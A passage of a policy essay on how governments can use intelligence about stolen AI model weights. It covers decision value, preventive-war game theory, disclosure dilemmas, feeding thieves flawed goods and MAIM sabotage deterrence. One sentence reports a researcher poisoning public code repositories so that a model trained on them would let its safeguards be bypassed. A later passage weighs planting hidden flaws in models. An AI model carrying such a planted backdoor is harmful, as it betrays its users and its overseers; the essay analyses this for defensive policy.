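At a 20 per cent probability of theft, the government can start the programme at once, for an average cost of 18, or wait for the source. Waiting costs an average of 14.8 if the source reports immediately. Each month of delay adds 0.36, because the source correctly reports a theft in 12 per cent of cases and a month's delay costs 3 in each of them. If the report takes about nine months or longer, waiting is no better than starting at once, so the source is worth nothing. If the model is outdated after ten months instead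 of 20, this limit falls to about four and a half months.

If frontier developers are only a few months ahead of one another, as Brundage estimates, many reports of theft will come too late to help, except where the danger continues after other models have caught up with the stolen one.

Defenders also have to consider how long a measure takes to prepare, because they can safely put off an expensive one only if they expect enough warning to get it ready. American leaders faced this problem before the first Soviet nuclear test. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) ask why President Truman didn't attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, even though senior officials seriously considered an attack.

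The usual explanations are that the losses and expense of a war would have been too great or that Americans would have thought it immoral. The United States had demobilised most of its forces and had few bombs, but Bas and Coe point out that it could have rearmed sooner. The large military build-up it began after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War took only two years.

They suggest that American leaders thought they had time to wait. With the first Soviet bomb expected in 1953, an official in 1948 could put off a two-year build-up and still expect to be ready. But the Americans didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated their nuclear programme, and the Soviets got the bomb four years earlier than expected.

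American policy may have depended on warning time that the undetected theft had used up. Bas and Coe acknowledge that they can't tell from their theory whether the estimate mattered or whether the expected toll of war would have deterred Truman anyway.

An AI developer's government could make a similar mistake. If it expects a rival to need two years to match a new model and schedules its defences accordingly, a theft could leave it unprepared for most of that time. It should therefore start preparing slow measures before it has proof of a theft, and wait for proof only when a measure can be taken quickly.

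### How a false alarm can lead to conflict

An alarm that justifies a defensive programme may not justify retaliation. In the example where the probability of theft starts at 20 per cent, an alarm raises it to 60 per cent, so four alarms in ten are false. After a false alarm, the government wastes 10 on the programme, but retaliating against an innocent country could do much more harm. If retaliation would lose 40 when the rival is innocent and gain 20 when it is guilty, it makes sense only when the probability of theft is above two thirds, which is higher than the probability after an alarm. If the probability starts at 5 per cent, about three alarms in four are false.

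If a government had mistaken the attack on Hugging Face for the work of a stolen OpenAI model, it could have punished an innocent country.

Political scientists have studied the most dangerous version of this problem, in which a state considers war to stop a rival from getting a powerful weapon. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose. In the game that Bas and Coe analyse, state A has the weapon and state B doesn't. Each year they bargain over something worth 1, and B has a probability λ of getting the weapon. A's chance of winning a war is p now and would fall to q once B has the weapon. A war would cost the two sides cA and cB in every later year as well, and each values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. With the terms rearranged, A attacks if:

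δλ/(1 − δ) × (p − q − cA − cB) > 1 − p + cA

The right side is what A gives up this year by fighting. To avoid a war, B would let A have the whole 1, but fighting brings A only p − cA on average. The left side is what A gains in later years by keeping B from getting the weapon, after allowing for the costs of war.

Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.6, each side's cost of war is 0.05, and δ is 0.9. A then attacks if B has more than about an 8 per cent chance of getting the weapon each year. If both costs double, the threshold rises to 22 per cent. If they total 0.3 or more, A never attacks. B would like to prevent the war by promising not to exploit the weapon later, but A has no reason to believe the promise.

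If B's chance of success grows over time, A does better to delay war until B is close to succeeding. B therefore has good reason to hide its progress and may succeed before A expects, as the Soviet Union did.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a state that has only imperfect information about its rival's progress towards a weapon. The state may attack because it learns that the weapon is close, or because it has heard nothing for so long that it assumes so. Suppose a programme has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing its first stage and, from that year on, a 10 per cent chance each year of completing the weapon. If no weapon has appeared and an intelligence agency has heard nothing, the probability that the programme is in its final stage is 28 per cent after one year, 60 per cent after three and 77 per cent after five. A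 state that attacks after a long silence may therefore find that the programme never got past the first stage.

There is some evidence that states behave this way. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the 2016 study, reports that preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases when estimates put the weapon less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent when it was further off. With 219 cases in all, these percentages represent at most 13 attacks, so the difference is suggestive at best. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the weapon seemed near, which is stronger evidence that estimates matter.

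Secrecy can cause a war even if the rival has no weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when a state can't hide an investment in a powerful weapon, because the threat of attack deters it from investing. If it could invest unnoticed, it might be tempted to build the weapon before revealing it. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

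*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) shows that a state may attack even when its intelligence correctly indicates that there is no bomb. In the paper's game, a weaker state secretly decides whether to build a bomb, and a stronger state with intelligence of a known accuracy decides whether to attack. If the weaker state doesn't build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some governments would rather risk an attack than allow inspections.

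In their numerical example, the intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the states that refuse inspection are building a bomb. After a report of "no bomb", the probability of a bomb is therefore still 53 per cent. When the intelligence correctly reports that a state refusing inspection has no bomb, the stronger state still attacks 37.5 per cent of the time. Including the cases in which the intelligence wrongly reports a bomb, the stronger state attacks half of the innocent states that refuse inspection.

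As with the theft source at a 50 per cent probability, a reassuring report isn't reliable enough to outweigh the earlier suspicion. More accurate intelligence makes the stronger state less aggressive. By the paper's formula, if the accuracy in this example were above 86 per cent, the stronger state would never attack after a report of "no bomb". (The paper gives the threshold as 82 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) The weaker state also gains because attacks become rarer, and Jelnov and colleagues note that it could even benefit from leaking information to its enemy.

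False information may have contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967. Bas and Coe cite historians who argue that Israel took Egyptian troop movements for the start of an attack on its nuclear programme, and that the Soviet Union had given Egypt false reports of Israeli war preparations. The historians' account is controversial.

Theories of this kind may exaggerate the danger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that most of them assume states know how the balance of power will change. When states have to estimate those changes from past and present strength, war is still possible but less common than these theories predict.

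These games also show a limit of Howard's method. Someone who decides alone can't lose by having more information, because they can always ignore it. But a rival may react to what it thinks its opponent knows. Bas and Coe's later study finds that better monitoring can sometimes encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. As Chicago Policy Review explains, a state that sees a rival making little progress may relax and give that rival a chance to succeed.

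Intelligence can also deter theft, because a rival that expects a defender to discover a theft and respond may decide not to steal the model. The intelligence would then have prevented a loss without changing the defender's own choices. The worked example leaves out this benefit.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

In the nuclear games, an attack can stop a rival from getting the weapon, but an attack can't reliably take away an AI model that a rival has already copied. Bombing a data centre might destroy the chips that run the model, but another copy could be on a disk in an office. A defender therefore has much less to gain from force than the United States had in the 1940s.

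A theft also gives less warning than a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme takes years and has stages that other countries can watch for, so it can make sense for them to wait to act until the weapon is nearly finished. Thieves can take a model in weeks, and most of the signs a defender could notice therefore appear only after the theft.

Uncertainty can also last much longer with a stolen model. When the United States detected the Soviet nuclear test in September 1949, it knew its monopoly was over. A rival can use a stolen model for years without doing anything as conspicuous, so a defender may still be unsure about the theft by the time the model is no longer worth stealing.

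Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected change in power is large, likely and lasting. The theft of one AI model may be likely, but a rival with good models of its own would probably gain only a few months. Under Bas and Coe's model, the defender would usually lose less from that shift in power than from a war, so it would have no reason to attack. The comparison with nuclear weapons would be closer if a stolen model could speed up the rival's own research so much that the defender never caught up.

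Mistaken suspicion is harder to correct when it concerns a stolen AI model than when it concerns a nuclear program. In the game by Jelnov and colleagues, an innocent state can avoid an attack by letting inspectors in. Inspectors can check a reactor or an enrichment plant, but they can't establish that a country has no copy of a two-terabyte file. If a government threatened to retaliate unless a rival proved it had no stolen model, even an innocent rival couldn't comply.

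## Which responses does the knowledge allow, and what do they cost?

A government that thinks a rival has stolen an AI model can do anything from warning the developer to sabotaging the data centre that runs the copy. Forceful responses generally need better evidence, and most of them give the rival clues about its source. The table is a rough guide and uses the American intelligence agencies' standard terms for probability.

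| Response | What the defender must know | How sure it must be | How fast it works | What the rival may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer and likely targets | Which developer, or whom the rival might attack | A suspicion is enough | Days | Little, unless someone leaks the warning or reacts visibly |
| Find and repair software flaws | Which model the rival has | A suspicion is enough | Days to find flaws, months to repair them | Almost nothing |
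| Change release plans | Which model, and how the thieves got it | Roughly even chance | Weeks | Little |
| Protest privately | Which state is responsible | Likely | Weeks to months | That the defender knows |
| Impose export controls or sanctions | Which companies or agencies benefit | Likely | Months to years | Whom the defender is watching |
| Accuse the rival publicly | Who did it, with evidence fit to publish | Very likely | Months, if at all | Whatever the evidence reveals |
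| Plant flawed goods | What the thieves want and how they get it | Very likely that only thieves will take them | Months | Nothing until it finds the flaws |
| Sabotage the rival's systems | Where the model runs and who controls it | Almost certain | Hours to months | That the defender can reach those systems |

### Quiet defences

A false warning wastes only a few days of a security team's time. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, urged national security agencies to help AI companies against distillation "upon request". Companies can ask for this help because they see distillation in their own logs. But a developer that hasn't noticed a theft of weights won't ask, so the agency has to contact it first.

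The developer then has to decide how quickly to react. Security teams often watch intruders until the team has found every way in, then block every route at once. Waiting is riskier when the intruders are stealing model weights. If 700 gigabytes of a 1.9-terabyte file have already left, the developer should stop the transfer immediately, even though the thieves will notice, because an incomplete file is of little use to them.

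If a rival steals the whole model file, the developer still has the original and can use it to find out what the stolen copy can do. It can train the refusals out of another copy and test how well that copy finds software flaws or helps with weapons design. The results show what the model could do when it was stolen, though the rival may have improved it since.

The developer can also use the model to search important software for flaws and tell the owners. It won't find exactly the same flaws as the thief, because a model's answers vary and the thief may give it better instructions. Suppose the thief finds 25 flaws, the developer finds 90 per cent of them, and the owners repair 80 per cent of those in time. The thief can still use seven, or 28 per cent. In this example, faster repairs help more than a more thorough search. If the owners repaired 95 per cent of the reported flaws in time,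 the thief would have about four left, compared with five if the developer found every flaw but the repair rate stayed at 80 per cent.

A rival learns almost nothing from a repair, since companies fix software all the time. But every attacker can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install the repair become easier targets.

After a theft, a developer may have reason to delay a release while it looks for an insider, or to speed one up. Developers sometimes hold back a model because people could misuse it. If a rival state already has the model, withholding it from power companies and hospitals doesn't stop the state from using it to attack them, and it prevents them from using the model to defend themselves. The developer could give such organisations early access and still withhold the model from the public, because criminals presumably don't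 have it yet. A long delay needs better evidence, because a developer that is only a few months ahead could lose most of its lead by waiting three months over a false alarm.

### Using a secret without losing the source

Policymakers sometimes have to choose between acting on their most sensitive intelligence and protecting its source. Penn CERL (2022), a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law, calls this dilemma common. Historians have rejected a popular story about such a choice, in which Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 so that Germany wouldn't realise Britain was reading its ciphers.

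The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that when a government reveals another state's offence, it gains support for punishing or stopping it, but the offender also learns how the government found out. The offender can then adapt by changing its communications, moving a facility, or arresting an informant. In one of their cases, Bosnian Serbs destroyed mass graves after Germany released surveillance photographs showing evidence of them.

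The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows both the benefits and the harms of disclosing intelligence. President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles, which won him support at home and put pressure on Moscow. Few people would say that he should have kept the photographs secret. But a CIA memo the next year complained that American intelligence had been "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid.

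Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm to future intelligence collection if the offender can't adapt or already knows about the method. Commercial satellite images of a data centre can therefore be revealed with little harm, but revealing an intercepted message from one of the few engineers who run a stolen model would do serious harm.

A government might decide whether to publish a source's report by roughly comparing the gain from publishing with the expected loss from exposing the source. Suppose the source prevents 3 units of loss a year and would last another five years, so it is worth 15 units. Publishing its latest report would gain 8 units but has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the source, an expected loss of 9, so the government should keep quiet. If it could prove the same fact in another way, with only a 10 per cent chance of exposing the source, the expected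 loss would fall to 1.5 and it should publish.

A provenance test may offer a way to show that a model was stolen without revealing the intelligence source. If an intercept shows that a commercial service runs on a stolen copy, the developer can buy access, try its secret phrase, and publish the result without mentioning the intercept. The developer would be wise to test several other services too, so that its interest in this one doesn't look like the result of a tip. This doesn't work for a model on a closed military network, where the intercept may be the only evidence.

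Another solution is to give the secret to an organisation that can act on it without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied this at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. When the agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, according to PoliSciData's summary of the article. A similar body for AI could compare a developer's unpublished model details with an intelligence agency's intercepts and report only whether they matched. No such body exists, and rivals would have reason to distrust one that relied on American intelligence, because the United States could choose which offences to report.

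### Why governments hide other states' offences

Governments may keep quiet even when their source is safe. Carnegie and Carson have also studied how the United States handled secret nuclear programmes after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their account, publicity backfires when the offender won't give up its programme and other countries would respond by starting their own, either because they feel threatened or because they conclude that the rule is weaker than they had thought.

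American officials believed both conditions applied to Israel in 1969. They had concluded that Israel had a bomb and that no pressure would make it disarm, and they feared that Arab states would seek bombs or Soviet protection. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon agreed to leave the programme alone if Israel kept it quiet. The United States publicised South Korea's programme because it thought it could stop it. It didn't expect to stop Brazil's programme, but publicised it too because it thought other countries were unlikely to react.

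A stolen AI model meets the first condition, because a defender can't make a rival give back a copied file. It less clearly meets the second. News of a successful theft might encourage other states to try, but capable intelligence services hardly need the idea. Silence also can't protect the authority of a treaty against stealing models, because there isn't one. And silence does more harm here than it did with Israel's bomb, because companies that a rival could attack with the stolen model need a warning.

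### Protests, penalties and the response of 2026

A private protest lets a rival change course without public embarrassment. The defender could ask the rival to stop attacking hospitals or not to pass the model on. The defender could check to some extent whether the attacks had stopped, but it could never verify that the rival had deleted its copy of the model. The rival would also learn from the protest what to hide, as India did from American complaints about its nuclear test preparations before 1998.

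Export controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model a state runs, but they can't stop the state from running one, because a single copy needs very few chips. They also constrain a company that sells AI to the public more than an intelligence service with a few servers.

American officials can restrict exports to a foreign company without publishing their evidence, so export restrictions expose a source less than a trial does, where prosecutors have to convince a jury. Prosecutors succeeded in January 2026, when a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to Mahmood.

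After the distillation findings of February 2026, the American government responded mainly with accusations and advice, from the White House memo in April to the advisory in September. The advisory came almost two years after the first campaign it described. The limits on overseas chips that took effect in November make training harder for Chinese companies in general. None of these steps punished any of the six companies in the advisory for distillation.

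The accusations put few secret sources at risk, since much of the evidence came from developers' logs, but they gave the distillers a chance to adapt. Anthropic had published some of the clues that connected the accounts, and a careful operator can avoid leaving them. The developers' own defences may have hindered the distillers more than the accusations did, if they helped delay Z.AI's flagship model. But Moonshot's reported switch to other American models suggests that when only some developers adopt a defence, distillers may just move to the models of those that haven't.

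CNAS's *Red Lines* (12 June 2026) criticised the US government for doing too little about Chinese AI. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the technical work was finished, and coordination with allies was "limited and ad hoc". CNAS also said that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024. That is slightly too strong, because the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on its export blacklist in January 2025.

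The criticism of the late assessments seems fair, since the analysts had already done the work. The lack of sanctions is easier to defend. China showed in 2025 that it could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and sanctions wouldn't undo the training companies had already done.

CNAS makes six recommendations, none of which is a new sanction. It wants the Commerce Department to assess each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release and report on China's AI industry twice a year. CISA would issue security alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where companies share warnings. The other proposals are security testing standards for cloud companies, a classified testing programme at the Energy Department, and monthly meetings with allies. CISA's September advisory only partly meets the recommendation for alerts, because it covers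 how Chinese companies collected data but not the dangers of using their models.

CNAS also argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether its owner stole it, distilled it or trained it from scratch. This is a good argument for defences that don't depend on proving theft. But a government still needs to know where the model came from before it punishes anyone or looks for a leak.

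### Feeding a thief flawed goods

The Farewell case is the best-known example of using knowledge of technology theft to deceive the thief. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence some 4,000 pages of documents, which President Mitterrand shared with President Reagan. The documents named more than 200 officers who collected Western technology. Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* says the KGB had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it sought, and the documents also showed what it still wanted.

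In January 1982 Gus Weiss, of Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply versions of the items on the list that would pass inspection but fail later. By his account, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

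Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything they had stolen. The plan also protected the source for longer than arrests would have, because a KGB officer might blame a faulty chip on the manufacturer but would suspect an informant if all his colleagues were expelled.

*Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that France later expelled 47 Soviet officials and other countries expelled about 150 officers, which agrees with Weiss's total of about 200. By then Vetrov could no longer be protected. He had missed a meeting in February 1982, just as the deception was starting, because he had killed a fellow KGB officer and was under arrest. The Soviet authorities later discovered his spying and executed him in 1983. The French were angry with the CIA for exposing their source, but Vetrov's own crime seems to have led to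 his discovery.

The theft and the expulsions are well established. The deception probably happened too, since the CIA's journal published Weiss's account, but its effect is harder to judge. Weiss, who was praising his own idea, says the Soviets never detected the programme, whereas Oleson says they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology.

An AI developer could try something similar by leaving a flawed model where only a thief would find it, or by giving worse answers to accounts it has linked to distillers. Mahmood describes evidence that hidden flaws can spread this way. In 2025 a researcher altered text in public code repositories at almost no cost, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and the researcher could then get past the model's safeguards.

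The harm to other people from hidden flaws could be much greater. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights, so a flaw meant for them could reach hospitals and businesses around the world, including American ones. A developer could also link an account to the wrong customer and give that customer bad answers. Giving answers that only lower a distilled model's quality is easier to justify than planting hidden flaws. But those answers may not fool the distillers for long, because the companies already check for signs of countermeasures, according to the September advisory.

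### The pipeline that may not have exploded

Most retellings of the Farewell case include a huge explosion in Siberia. The story comes from Thomas Reed, another member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, who published it in 2004. He wrote that the CIA had altered Canadian software before the KGB stole it, and that the software later raised the pressure in a gas pipeline until it burst. He called the blast the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

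Weiss, who proposed the deception, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, retells Reed's story but says the archive had found no government documents about the explosion. Oleson accepts the story in his main text, but his footnotes cite the scholar Thomas Rid, who considers the evidence too thin to count it as a proven case.

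The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* quotes Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region in 1982. He remembered one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. He said that investigators blamed poor construction, that nobody was hurt, and that workers repaired the damage in a day. As a KGB veteran, he had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA fooled his service.

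The dates support him on one point, since the planted software can't have caused an explosion in April. Weiss didn't propose the deception until January 1982, and Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months before it failed. Reed may have meant a different explosion, since accounts of the date range from April to the end of October, but nobody has produced evidence of one. The pipeline story shouldn't count as proof that planted software can do such damage.

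### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to disrupt a state's project before it succeeds, because a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

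States begin with espionage and can escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Each state should make clear in advance what would provoke it to respond. The main example of such a provocation is a project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, because AI could then improve very quickly.

This depends heavily on good intelligence. A state has to know that a rival has started such a project, how far along it is, and where it is. If the state attacks too early, it may start a conflict over nothing, and if it waits too long, the threat has failed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also propose inspections and other forms of transparency, so that states don't have to rely on spies alone.

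Covert sabotage also reduces what an agency can learn. An agency with access to a rival's training system can watch the project or disrupt it, but disruption will probably lead the rival to look for the intruder and cut off its access. The agency may then have less information about the project when both governments are most alarmed.

Sabotage would be much less effective against a stolen copy than against frontier development, which needs billions of dollars of equipment in buildings that are hard to hide. A rival that used the copy to automate its AI research would need far more chips, and sabotage might then slow it down.

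Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They also warn against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. By this reasoning, some security measures that prevent theft could make war more likely. That is a weak argument for leaving weights unprotected, since criminals and terrorists could steal them too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI from such groups.

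### The critics and the replies

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay to answer several critics. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that outsiders can't observe AI development well and that sudden advances could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed limits would reduce them.

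The reply is only partly convincing. Governments would spy on such projects, and perhaps sabotage them, even without a theory. But a government that declares a policy of sabotage has more reason to act on a doubtful report, because ignoring one would make its threats less credible. The inspections would help, but only if rivals agree to them.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is plausible, but it is a smaller benefit than preventing the project.

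David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and states could agree on earlier limits if the time proved shorter. An earlier limit gives rivals more time to respond but is harder to justify enforcing, because the project looks more like ordinary research at that stage.

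Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. They also doubted that states could reliably identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They also said that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because the fear of sabotage deters a state regardless of who would carry it out.

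That last point fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use limited sabotage as a warning, with each step showing that they are ready to go further. A state can't respond to a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, and it may not recognise covert sabotage as a warning, since large training runs also fail by accident. The Hugging Face case showed that good records alone don't always identify an attacker, so the state might even blame the wrong country.
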